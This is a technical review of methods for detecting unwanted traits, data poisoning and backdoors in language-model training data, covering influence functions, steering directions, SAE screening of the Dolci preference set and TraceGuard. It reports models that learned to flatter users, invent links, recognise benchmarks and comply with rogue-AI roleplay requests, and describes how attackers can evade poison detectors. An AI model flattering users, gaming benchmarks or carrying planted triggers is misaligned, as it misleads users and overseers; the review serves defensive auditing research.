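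| Group | Definition | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Scores at least 70 already, and the direction adds 10 points or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Scores below 70, and the direction adds at least 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Scores below 70 and barely moves, or the model won't provide usable examples | 1 | 6 |

Evil was one of the intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write evil answers whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so there were no evil answers to average. Safety training can therefore make it harder to extract the directions an auditor most wants.

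Zeng and colleagues got around this by using a public variant of the model that had been fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. The variant gave evil answers often enough to compute a direction from them, and adding that direction to the unmodified gpt-oss-20b raised its evil score to 62 at the best setting. The standard deviation was 44, so most answers must have been either very evil or not evil at all. Some of the remaining refusals came after the model had begun reasoning towards a harmful answer.

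All nine natural traits for AI agents, such as being goal-oriented, were already so strong in both models that adding their directions changed little. If training data made one of them stronger still, a score out of 100 would have little room to rise.

In their audit, Zeng and colleagues didn't compare the directions with random ones of the same length, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers. They tested whether a direction can push a model towards a trait, but not whether it can help detect the trait in training data, which an auditor needs it to do. Testing one trait across five layers and six strengths took 3 to 13 hours on a single GPU, so checking a long list of traits this way would take a lot of GPU time.

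Some directions detect their trait much better than others. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the trait scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), an impoliteness direction separated contemptuous answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98, but a sycophancy direction, used in reverse to pick out answers that push back against the user, had an AUROC of only 0.57.

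A direction that perfectly separates held-out examples of a trait can still respond to something else in training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight such directions to compare two kinds of training text that taught a model the same seven false facts. Only the sycophancy direction distinguished the two kinds of text for every fact, with differences of 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. But the prompt for the higher-scoring text told the model writing it to assert the claim and never qualify it, which is itself compliant behavior. The researchers couldn't tell whether the direction had detected the cause of the later misalignment or just the tone of their own instructions.

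### Asking the questions before training

An auditor who has test questions can skip the trait direction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the task of predicting a model's behaviour before training Data2Behavior. Their method runs each training example through the original model, records the activations at the last token and averages them over the dataset:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

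They do this separately at every layer. They then ask the original model their test questions, and at each layer replace its activation $a$ with

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha \bar h$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the altered model keeps naming pandas as its favourite animal, the method predicts that training on the data would have a similar effect. No parameters change.

The main test used datasets meant to make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. People and language models had screened out anything that seemed related to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target when asked about its favourites.

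| Target | Original model | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted a modest rise, but the actual rise was much larger. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the model's mentions of the city fell. Fine-tuning on normal data also cut those mentions, to 0.8%, and compared with that control, the biased data raised the preference slightly. The method may have detected a real push towards New York but missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning in general.

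A keyword filter and a GPT-4o judge predicted nothing for any target, so the method improves on them by giving some warning. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted 23.2% for pandas, but the real figure was 63.4%. The researchers describe the method's predictions for Gemma-3-12b-it, an open model from Google, as close to the real results.

The method was less convincing on safety. The original Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of attacks:

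| Training data | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly predicted that every dataset would make the model less safe. But it ranked both instruction datasets as more dangerous than both code datasets, when the reverse was true.

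In one of the team's own checks, subtracting twice the average for the instructions that mention safety raised the unsafe rate to 48%, about as much as adding it did. At least for that dataset, the rise may have come from disturbing the model at all, rather than from anything specific in the data. For the Reagan data, adding the average raised mentions of Reagan and subtracting it lowered them, as expected.

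The choice of $\alpha$ is another problem because it greatly affects the prediction. With an average taken from four Reagan examples, the method predicted 15.6% at $\alpha = 1$, 17.6% at 2 and 0% at 3, where the text tends to collapse into repetition. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, but an auditor who hasn't trained the model doesn't know which result is best.

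The four examples worked nearly as well as 256, but only because every example in the dataset carried the bias. If 1% of a dataset is biased and the rest is neutral, the bias in the average is a hundred times weaker. But clean data did little to weaken the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so averaging could hide biased examples that would still affect the trained model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder and leave it for future work.

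The advantage of prediction over fine-tuning is speed. On Qwen3-14B, predictions took 449 and 459 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 and 1,708 for fine-tuning. On Gemma, they took about a tenth as long as fine-tuning. If fine-tuning takes under an hour, however, a cautious auditor might prefer to fine-tune a test copy and ask it the questions directly.

### Working back from a bad output

Sometimes the first evidence is a bad answer from the trained model. An auditor can use that answer as the measurement $f$ in an influence function and look for the training examples that made it more likely. As the earlier results suggest, the examples with the highest scores are often the wrong ones. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard influence methods, including EK-FAC, often fail to trace a poisoned model's mistakes to the poisoned data.

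The method measures how the scores change when the input is altered. Suppose someone has trained an image classifier to call any picture with a yellow sticker a frog. The auditor takes one misclassified picture and alters it in a way that should break the link with the poison, perhaps by blurring the sticker. Poisoned training images influenced the original mistake through the sticker, so their influence should drop sharply, while the influence of clean images should hardly change. The auditor then removes the examples with the largest drops and retrains the model.

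In tests on three kinds of attack and three image datasets, this method removed the effects of poisoning better than the five other detectors the researchers tried. They claim to assume no prior knowledge of the attack. The auditor doesn't need to know about the sticker, but someone must have noticed a wrong answer, and the transformation must break the link without disturbing much else. It isn't clear what transformation would do this for a model that has become a little too flattering, since no sticker triggers the flattery.

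*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) applies a related idea to text, but flags examples whose influence doesn't change after a transformation that reverses the text's meaning, such as adding the phrase "Sorry NOT". The influence of a normal film review should change sign. A poisoned review that teaches the model to associate James Bond with positive labels should keep its influence, because the name is still there.

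Li tested this on a small T5 model with 50,000 training examples, of which 1,000 were poisoned. The detector flagged 653 examples, and 23 of them were poisoned. Picking 653 examples at random would have found about 13 poisoned ones. The true positive rate was 2.3%, so nearly all the poison remained in the data.

Li nevertheless reports that removing the flagged examples and retraining made the model answer roughly like a clean one. The 23 poisons may have been unusually harmful, as Li's term "critical poisons" suggests. But the attack was weak, raising the share of positive answers from 62.1% to only 64.4% across all test tasks. The main results also don't include a model retrained after removing 653 random examples, and without that comparison it is hard to know what the detector contributed.

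It did better on maths problems, where Li changed the names in 1% of the training questions to "James Bond" and the answers to "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the phrase disappeared from the model's answers. A person skimming the dataset would probably also have noticed the phrase.

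This paper also claims that its method needs no prior knowledge of the attack. In the film-review test, though, the scores measured influence on the 100 test inputs with the highest concentration of the poisoned keywords. (The maths test used the first 100 test questions.) Li argues that in practice people would start from harmful outputs they had observed, which is reasonable but makes the method depend on those outputs. The transformation also has to suit the task. Putting "Do NOT calculate" in front of the maths problems failed to reverse the scores.

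Xiao and Aranguri avoid influence functions and compare activations instead. They take a prompt $x$ that the model answers differently after DPO, and run both the old answer and the new one through the model as it was before DPO. They do the same with the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair:

$$b = h(x, y_{\text{new}}) - h(x, y_{\text{old}}), \qquad d = h(x_d, y^+) - h(x_d, y^-)$$

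The score of a training pair is the cosine between $b$ and $d$. A high score means the pair pushes the model in the direction its behaviour moved.

They used this on OLMo 2 7B, which had picked up a fault from its real DPO data. The model refused harmful requests, but complied about 7% of the time if the request came with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". They averaged $b$ over 150 such prompts and ranked all 378,341 training pairs. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining from the same starting point lowered the rate of harmful responses to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead lowered it to 1.7%. Ranking the pairs this way cost about $30 and gave better results than a gradient-based method, which cost $320, or a language-model judge, which cost $500.

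This result is much better than the deletion results of Luo and colleagues or Rosser and Lee, and it comes from a real accident. One likely reason is that some of the bad pairs were openly bad, with a preferred response that complied with a harmful request and a rejected one that refused. It could be much harder to remove a trait this way when thousands of innocent-looking examples strengthen it together.

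### Training a model on its own answers

A good test of any method for detecting amplification is to give it the original model's own answers. If a model flatters users 20% of the time, its answers contain plenty of flattery, and a judge that counted flattering examples would raise an alarm. But SFT on a fair sample of those answers should leave the rate at about 20%. The average pull on the parameters is zero at the start of training, because the model's probabilities always add up to 1:

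$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The projection difference passes this test. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so they differ only by chance and the average is close to zero. Influence scores also pass if the auditor computes the gradients on the original model, because their average is that same zero multiplied by other terms. Data2Behavior's method may not pass, because the average activation of a model's own answers isn't zero, and adding it to the model could change the answers to the test questions. An obvious remedy would be to subtract that average first.

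Now suppose someone has the model write several answers to each prompt and keeps the most flattering. Every answer is still the model's own work, so a filter that looks for surprising text has nothing unusual to find. But the dataset as a whole is no longer typical of the model. If flattering answers have a projection of 5 and all others have a projection of 1, the result is:

| Answers per prompt | Flattering answers in the data | Projection difference |
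|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 59% | 1.56 |
| 8 | 83% | 2.53 |
| 16 | 97% | 3.09 |

SFT moves the model's rate of flattery towards the rate in the data, so the score rises with the risk. With 1,000 prompts and four answers to each, the standard error is about 0.08, so a difference of 1.56 would be easy to detect. This approach should also work on data chosen by a subtler rule, such as logit-linear selection, if the auditor has a direction for the right trait.

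Scores for single examples are much less informative. Even in a fair sample, 16% of examples will look suspicious by chance because the training response flatters and the auditor's fresh answer doesn't.

Rare traits are also hard to detect. If the model shows a trait in 0.1% of answers, picking the strongest of four answers raises that to 0.4%. With the same projections, the difference over 1,000 prompts would be 0.012, little more than one standard error. With 10,000 prompts, it would be reasonably clear.

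The comparison also has to use the right model. In OpenAI's account of the goblins, responses from a model that already overused the word went into later SFT data. That data might have scored close to zero for goblins when compared with the same model's answers, but it would have scored much higher when compared with an older model's. Differences in the system prompt or sampling settings can also distort the score, so the auditor should generate answers with the same settings and system prompt as the training data where possible.

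With DPO, it is better to compare the preferred response with the rejected one than with the original model's own answers, because DPO trains on the difference between the two responses. Suppose the original model's answers have an average projection of 3 on the flattery direction, and a pair has a preferred response at 2 and a rejected one at 0. This pair favours flattery, even though its preferred response is less flattering than the model's average answer. Xiao and Aranguri's $d$ measures the difference between the two responses directly.

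### Traits that aren't on the list

Each of these methods needs the auditor to name a trait, think of a question or notice a bad answer. Thinking of a question is slightly easier than naming a trait, because someone who asks about favourite animals can find a preference for pandas without thinking of pandas first. But a question about animals won't uncover a preference for a politician.

Checking a dataset for more traits produces more false alarms. If an auditor checks a clean dataset for 53 traits, with a 5% false positive rate for each and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. Keeping the overall rate at 5% requires lowering the rate for each trait to about 0.1%, which makes small amounts of amplification harder to detect.

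The traits that belong on the list are also hard to guess. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. The participants were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier language model scored 86%, so a model may be a better source of suggestions than a colleague. But Ye and colleagues consider the range of possible side effects too large to check in full.

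Scoring data for a list of broad traits can still reveal some unexpected effects. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and dishonesty is an obvious trait to include. Narrower habits are easier to miss. If OpenAI had checked the goblin data for humour, the score might well have gone up, but staff would have expected that because they wanted the personality to be playful.

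## Finding amplified traits without naming them

An auditor who would never think to check for goblins needs target-agnostic screening, which means checking data or a model for unwanted changes without knowing the target behaviour. The method can use the original model, the training data, some clean data for comparison and, if training has already happened, the fine-tuned model. It cannot use the trait's name, examples of the trait, test questions written to bring it out or a bad answer that someone has already noticed.

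Such a method can assess the whole dataset, describe what the model will probably learn, or list suspicious examples. Wang and colleagues designed Data2Behavior to assess the whole dataset and left finding the responsible examples to future work. Their method isn't quite target-agnostic because it needs test questions.

A description is often the most useful result, because somebody still has to decide whether the change is unwanted. A fair test would plant a trait without telling the person using the method what it is, then measure how far down the list of predictions they had to read to find it. It would also include clean datasets to count false alarms.

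### What the auditor doesn't know

Suppose a dataset teaches a model to flatter people who send it theories about physics. The auditor may not suspect flattery but may be able to find it by searching a catalogue of thousands of concepts. The main difficulty is that thousands of comparisons produce many false alarms.

If the catalogue has no suitable entry, someone has to compare the examples and describe the trait. A language model can do this, but its description may be too broad. For example, "more creative writing" could correctly describe a dataset that teaches a much stranger trait.

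The auditor may also not know which prompts bring out the trait. Even an auditor who has guessed the trait could miss it, since a model that flatters people only about physics could pass a general test for flattery. The methods below differ in how well they work when the auditor doesn't know the trait or the prompts that bring it out.

### A catalogue of concepts

*Anatomy of Post-Training* gets its catalogue from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a long list of features:

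$$h \approx b + \sum_g a_g d_g$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, $d_g$ is the direction of feature $g$, and $a_g$ is how strongly that feature fires. Most of the $a_g$ are zero for any given token. Training finds the features without anyone choosing them in advance, and a language model then reads text on which each feature fires and writes a label for it. A persona vector also represents a concept as a direction, but someone has to name the trait first.

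The researchers trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT. A single feature can be very narrow, such as one for bold text in one format, so the researchers grouped features that tended to fire on the same texts into 814 clusters.

They then used the SAE to examine Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the developers of OLMo use for DPO:

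1. Run both responses in each pair through the model and record how often each feature fires.
2. For each feature, count +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
3. Average these counts over the features in a cluster.
4. Group the training pairs by topic, using the features that fire in either response.
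5. For each topic and cluster, subtract the average score on all other topics from the average score on that topic.

The score for cluster $R$ on one training pair is

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g \in R}\left[\mathbf{1}(c_g > 0.01) - \mathbf{1}(r_g > 0.01)\right]$$

where $c_g$ and $r_g$ are the shares of tokens on which feature $g$ fires in the preferred and rejected responses, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. Suppose a flattery cluster has ten features, and six pass the threshold in the preferred response but only two in the rejected one. The score is 0.4. If the average score is 0.30 for pairs about physics and 0.02 elsewhere, the final difference is 0.28.

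The researchers grouped pairs by topic, without considering which response the annotators preferred. Grouping pairs by the difference between responses would have guaranteed groups with large differences. The subtraction in the last step corrects for patterns such as preferred responses being longer, since many features are more likely to fire in longer responses.

But the subtraction also removes any tendency that the whole dataset shares. If the flattery score averaged 0.30 on every topic, the difference would be zero even though DPO would push the model hard towards flattery. An auditor also needs to check the averages before subtraction.

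With 512 topics and 814 clusters, there are about 417,000 possible comparisons. To reduce false alarms, the researchers split the data in half and kept a result only if it had the same sign in both halves. A comparison with no real effect would still pass that check about half the time, so separating real effects from false alarms depends mostly on the ranking, which by default uses the smaller of the two halves' effects.

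The researchers also built a method that starts from the prompts. It groups features that fire together in prompts, selects the prompts that show each group most strongly, and tests whether the preferred and rejected responses to those prompts differ in an unusual way. This can distinguish data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice, whereas an overall count of refusals would mix the two.

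### What the R² of 0.9 measures

The prediction is based on the log-odds rule from the section on strengthening a tendency. If the reward behind the preferences is a sum of scores, one for each concept, then each concept adds a term to a response's log probability. Concepts that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones should therefore become more common. This assumes that the concepts are independent.

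To test the prediction, the researchers trained the model on Dolci with DPO, sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after training, and measured how much each cluster's activity had changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between clusters in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), compared with 58% for the view that starts from prompts.

This is a good result for a method that needs no list of behaviours, but it doesn't mean the method predicts 90% of a model's new behaviours. The researchers measured both the predictions and the results with SAE features, so both would miss any behaviour the SAE failed to capture. On Dolci, the SAE reproduced 83% of the variance in the model's activations, and the remaining 17% could contain something important. $R^2$ can also be high when the method correctly predicts a few large changes, such as heavier formatting, but gets many smaller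 ones wrong.

The figures come from one 8-billion-parameter model, one dataset and prompts from that same dataset. They also describe the relative sizes of the changes. How far the model moves overall depends on training choices such as $\beta$ and the learning rate, which the comparison of responses doesn't include. (Anyone trying to reproduce the work will also have to resolve a disagreement between the paper's main text and its appendix about which layer and which training text the SAE used.)

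Goodfire, the authors' company, is building the method into Silico, its platform for designing models, so it has a financial interest in these results. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's account of the work, claims to predict accurately what "RL" will amplify, but the reported test used DPO. It also argues that measuring a model's concepts is better than having a language model read the dataset and guess, but the main experiments don't compare the two. A frontier language model predicted side effects well in Ye and colleagues' test, so it would be a serious competitor.

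### What turned up in Dolci

The clearest finding was that Dolci weakened models' refusals. In some pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request framed as fiction, and the rejected response refused. Goodfire quotes one in which the user casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer.

After DPO, models complied with more harmful requests on standard tests. This happened with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two OLMo models trained on Dolci, and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so part of the change was probably a greater willingness to answer any request.

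The view that starts from prompts turned up narrower problems:

- When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more links. The researchers checked some by hand and found that almost all were invented.
- It praised users who sent it nonsensical or pseudo-profound theories about physics. The model before DPO had answered them neutrally.
- It had become better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, which could make its scores on those benchmarks misleading.
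- It enthusiastically wrote a very specific kind of fan fiction, in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. In the training pairs, the preferred responses described this in detail and the rejected ones politely declined.

Probably no one would have thought to write a test for the fish in advance. The physics case is perhaps more worrying, because scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed after DPO. An auditor who suspected flattery and ran an ordinary test for it would probably have concluded that the data was fine.

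These findings show that the method can find problems nobody had named. Because the researchers picked out some of the most interesting cases, the findings don't show how often the method is wrong. Measuring that would require testing a random sample of its predictions.

Earlier training also contributed to at least one case. When the team adapted its search to OLMo's SFT data, which has no rejected responses, it found a much larger cluster of the questionable fan fiction than in the DPO data. DPO may therefore have strengthened a tendency that SFT had already introduced.

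### Planting goblins on purpose

The researchers also planted mentions of goblins in the data, as a reference to OpenAI's accident. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to include goblins. For about 5% of the prompts, they also added DPO pairs in which the preferred response mentioned goblins and the rejected one didn't. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of mostly logic and problem-solving questions.

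They also changed the SFT data because some of the traits they studied were absent from the original model, and DPO is poor at teaching a behaviour that a model almost never shows. They could have used a lower $\beta$ and a higher learning rate instead, but that damaged the model's general abilities. So in the test they implanted a habit with SFT and then amplified it with DPO.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* describes an experiment in which the researchers started from the trait they had planted, although Goodfire says that the pipeline was able to "identify and intervene on" this habit. They had GPT-4.1-mini write answers with and without goblins, computed a direction from the difference, and used it to prevent the model being trained from learning the habit. The direction perfectly separated the two kinds of answer on 200 new prompts, which is not surprising because one kind repeatedly used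 the word "goblin".

This tests whether the method can remove a known trait. It is much weaker evidence that someone could discover an unknown one. Counting words in the preferred and rejected responses would also have revealed these goblins.

### Four ways to keep a trait out

Once an auditor has found an unwanted trait, the researchers suggest four ways to stop DPO from strengthening it:

- Data filtering removes the training pairs, or just the words, that show the trait.
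- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training, and leaves it out afterwards.
- Activation steering adds the trait direction to the model's activations during training.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward.

The last three give the preference another explanation. If an instruction to flatter already makes the preferred response more likely, the parameters don't have to change as much to fit the pair. For steering and prompting, the paper writes the new DPO loss as

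$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \Delta_\theta + \lambda \Delta A\right)$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the usual DPO gap between the two responses, $\Delta A$ is how much more the steering or prompt helps the preferred response than the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. At the start of training, $\Delta_\theta$ is zero. If $\lambda \Delta A$ is also zero, the pull on the gap is proportional to $1 - \sigma(0)$, or 0.5. If $\lambda \Delta A$ is 2, the pull falls to 0.12, about a quarter as much.

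All four methods reduced the planted traits. Removing single words worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on a few particular words.

Removing words and reward shaping worked best on real formatting habits. The researchers targeted bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes one at a time, but reducing one usually reduced the others too. Using SAE features made the changes more specific but reduced the habits less overall. The researchers think this is because the SAE splits a habit like using bold into separate features for different contexts, so correcting some of them leaves the rest unchanged.

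For safety, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of the results. Steering the preferred responses towards refusal seemed to teach the model to resist the refusal direction. Steering worked better on the rejected responses, which often contained the refusals that DPO was discouraging.

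The narrower behaviours were harder to prevent. The best method reduced the invented links, the praise for bad physics, the fan fiction and the benchmark recognition on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable. Even the links remained more common than before DPO. Using a text search to remove fan fiction from the data also didn't stop DPO from making the model write more of it. The researchers suggest that other examples in the data pushed the model towards related writing, which increased the fan fiction too.

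General sycophancy barely responded to reward shaping either. The model already scored high before DPO, and Dolci contained few examples of sycophancy outside physics. A stronger correction brought the score back to roughly its earlier level, and strengthening the correction further only reduced the model's accuracy.

The same tool can strengthen a trait. When the researchers used reward shaping to encourage playfulness, the model became steadily more playful as they increased the weight, but it performed somewhat worse on other tasks.

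### Poison that has to pull together

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to find suspicious examples without describing the trait. They argue that an attacker can disguise each poisoned example, but a small poisoned set must still have a large combined influence to change a model trained mostly on clean data.

Let $J$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the target behaviour, and suppose the attack succeeds if the poison raises $J$ by at least $\kappa$. The rise is

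$$\Delta J = \epsilon \sum_{z} I(z) + R$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, $z$ is a pattern that poisoned examples share, such as a trigger or an association between two concepts, and $I(z)$ is the combined push from examples with that pattern. $R$ is whatever the sum leaves out, including interactions between examples. If $R$ is too small to make the attack succeed alone, at least one of the $m$ patterns must satisfy

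$$I(z) \geq \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\epsilon\, m}$$

Suppose $\kappa = 0.5$, $|R| = 0.1$ and there are four patterns. If 1% of the data is poisoned, at least one pattern needs a push of 10. If every example is poisoned, a push of 0.1 is enough. The argument is strongest for small poisoned sets. It helps little when a whole dataset leans slightly, as with the number lists from an owl-loving teacher. It may also fail for the backdoors that Clarke and colleagues strengthened by adding clean data, because the backdoors' effect depends heavily on interactions.

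A strong combined push doesn't guarantee that the examples look alike, but there is some reason to expect it. For one linear layer of the model, the similarity between the gradients of examples $i$ and $j$ is

$$\langle g_i, g_j \rangle = \langle h_i, h_j \rangle\, \langle \delta_i, \delta_j \rangle$$

where $h$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. Examples that push towards the same target should have similar $\delta$, so if their inputs are similar too, their effects add up instead of cancelling out.

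The defender can't measure these gradients before training the model. TraceGuard therefore uses a public model that represents images and text in a shared space, and computes six substitutes:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | How closely an example's text matches the texts paired with similar images |
| Text-to-image support | How closely its image matches the images paired with similar texts |
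| Neighbour disagreement | Whether moving to similar images and then to similar texts leads to different examples from moving in the opposite order |
| Image-text support gap | How much less similar an example is to its neighbours in one medium when compared in the other |
| Text-span frequency | How often the example's most common phrase appears in the dataset |
| Text-span erasure gain | How much better the text matches the texts of similar images after removing one phrase |

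The method combines these into five rankings and counts how many place each example in the top 10%. It uses those counts to choose how much data to remove, so the user doesn't need to know how much is poisoned. It then adjusts the selection, for instance by adding examples that share an uncommon phrase with those already suspected.

In tests on 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack measure was at most 1% after training on the filtered data.

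Removing most of the poisoned examples didn't always stop an attack. In one case, the method removed 91% of them, but the attack's success rate after training went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all of them brought it down to 1.55%.

It also needs enough poisoned data to work. On an attack called BadCLIP++, it missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%, where, under the theory, each example must push the model hardest. The examples may push that hard without the six features revealing it.

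TraceGuard is also poor at recognising a clean dataset. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples in clean single-source datasets and 20% of those in a clean mixture. The removals show only which examples are unusual, so an auditor can't treat them as evidence of an attack. An attacker who knew about the method could sometimes evade it. Using two alternative phrasings in one attack cut the share of poison TraceGuard caught from 100% to about 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

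These results don't cover text-only fine-tuning. Nine of the attacks fine-tune language models that accept images, but five of the six features compare images with text. One could try comparing prompts with responses instead, although good responses to similar prompts are often very different. The attacks also mostly teach the model a false association or a response to a trigger, so we can learn little from the results about a model that becomes slightly more flattering in general.

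### Sorting gradients and changes in behaviour

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, works with the training gradients directly. An influence function needs a behaviour to measure, but this method looks for patterns in the gradients alone. It computes a gradient $g_i$ for each training document, rescales it and writes it as a combination of a few shared components, or atoms:

$$g_i \approx \sum_k a_{ik} d_k$$

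Each $d_k$ is a way of changing the model's parameters that several documents share, and most of the weights $a_{ik}$ are zero. Among 500 atoms, the most coherent matched recognisable kinds of task, including refusal, arithmetic, trivia and yes-or-no questions, even though nobody had labelled the documents with these behaviours.

Rosser then changed the model's parameters along some of the atoms to see whether its behaviour changed. One atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and another cut systematic refusals from 50% to zero. This is good evidence that the atoms correspond to behaviours, not just to groups of similar documents. But arithmetic and refusal are easy to recognise, and finding a preference that nobody suspected would be a harder test. A weak tendency that every document shares may also be hard to find, because the method is meant to find components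 that only some documents share.

Xiao and Aranguri adapted their method for tracing bad answers so that it no longer needs a bad answer. They took random prompts from a collection of real users' conversations and a random sample of training pairs. For each prompt, they used the same cosine score to compare the change in the model's answer with each training pair. They then grouped prompts and training pairs that had similar score patterns. The groups included formatting changes, longer answers, pairs that correctly preferred a refusal and a set of contaminated pairs.

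This method requires almost no prior knowledge of the trait or the affected prompts, but someone still has to read the groups and recognise the problem. It also requires a trained model and a random sample with enough affected prompts to form a group.

### When a trait has no concept of its own

The concept-based methods assume that the model represents the unknown trait and that the catalogue contains it. That seems reasonable for many personality traits, given the evidence that models learn them in pretraining. But even when a model represents a trait, the trait may not stand out in a comparison of SAE features.

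A trait such as flattery could be spread over several clusters, including warmth, agreement, enthusiasm and a reluctance to correct mistakes. Suppose a dataset raises each of 50 clusters by one standard error. Keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% across 814 clusters requires a threshold of about four standard errors, so probably none of the 50 would pass. If their errors are independent, their combined shift is about seven standard errors, but detecting it this way requires knowing in advance which clusters to combine.

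In a dataset as large as Dolci, the standard errors are tiny, so many small shifts would pass the threshold. Most would be harmless, though, and ranking them by size would put the 50 small ones below larger changes in formatting and length.

The scoring rule can also hide a gradual change. It checks only whether a feature fires on more than 1% of the tokens in each response. If the same warmth features pass that threshold in both responses, the pair scores zero for warmth, even if those features fire far more strongly in the preferred response. The rule reduces noise, but it also discards small, consistent differences that can shift a model when thousands of examples share them.

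Concepts can also interact. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures how models' behaviour changes when different combinations of SAE features are removed. Adding up the features' separate effects gave better predictions than doing the same with arbitrary directions in the same space. But including interactions between pairs of features improved the predicted ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings. In one test, a measure of how well the predicted and real rankings matched rose from 0.59 to 0.78. An auditor who checks concepts one at a time could therefore underestimate a trait that depends on several together.

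A trait that appears in a narrow context is easier to find if the method can isolate that context. Prompt groups in Dolci often contained only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. If the flattery score is 0.5 higher in 260 pairs with physics prompts, the average for the whole dataset rises by 0.0005. A comparison limited to those pairs would show the full 0.5, which is why starting from prompts could find something that general tests missed. But if physics prompts made up only a tenth of their group, the group's difference would shrink to 0.05.

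This view cannot isolate some rare contexts because it discards any feature that fires on fewer than 200 prompts, which keeps the number of comparisons manageable. Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to make a model misread texts about James Bond, so a feature specific to James Bond might be discarded before the search begins. More general features for films or spies would probably remain, but they would also fire on many clean examples, making the effect of the poison look smaller.

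## Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original

Before training, an auditor has to predict how the small effects of thousands of examples will combine. After training, the auditor can give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and compare their responses. The differences already reflect the learning rate and any interactions between examples. Some comparisons don't need the training data, which helps if someone else fine-tuned the model and published it without the data.

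Comparing the two models requires a training run, and another each time someone changes the data to fix a problem. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so the auditor has to separate the unwanted differences from the ones the developer intended.

### Finding the affected task

*Localize-and-Detect*, from October 2026, describes an audit for poisoning that affects a single task, the kind of attack collected in PoisonForge. In one case, a few poisoned examples teach a model to mention Guatemala when someone asks for a short verse. The attack has no trigger phrase, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the word.

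The auditor needs to query both models and see the probabilities they give to the next token. The search for the task has four steps:

1. Collect prompts for many candidate tasks. The researchers used 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts each.
2. Have the original model continue each prompt for up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most likely one.
3. Give both models the same prompt and continuation, and record the probabilities each gives to the next token at every position.
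4. Average the difference between the two sets of probabilities over each task, and keep the three tasks with the largest averages.

The difference at one position is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_f \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_o \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_f + p_o)$$

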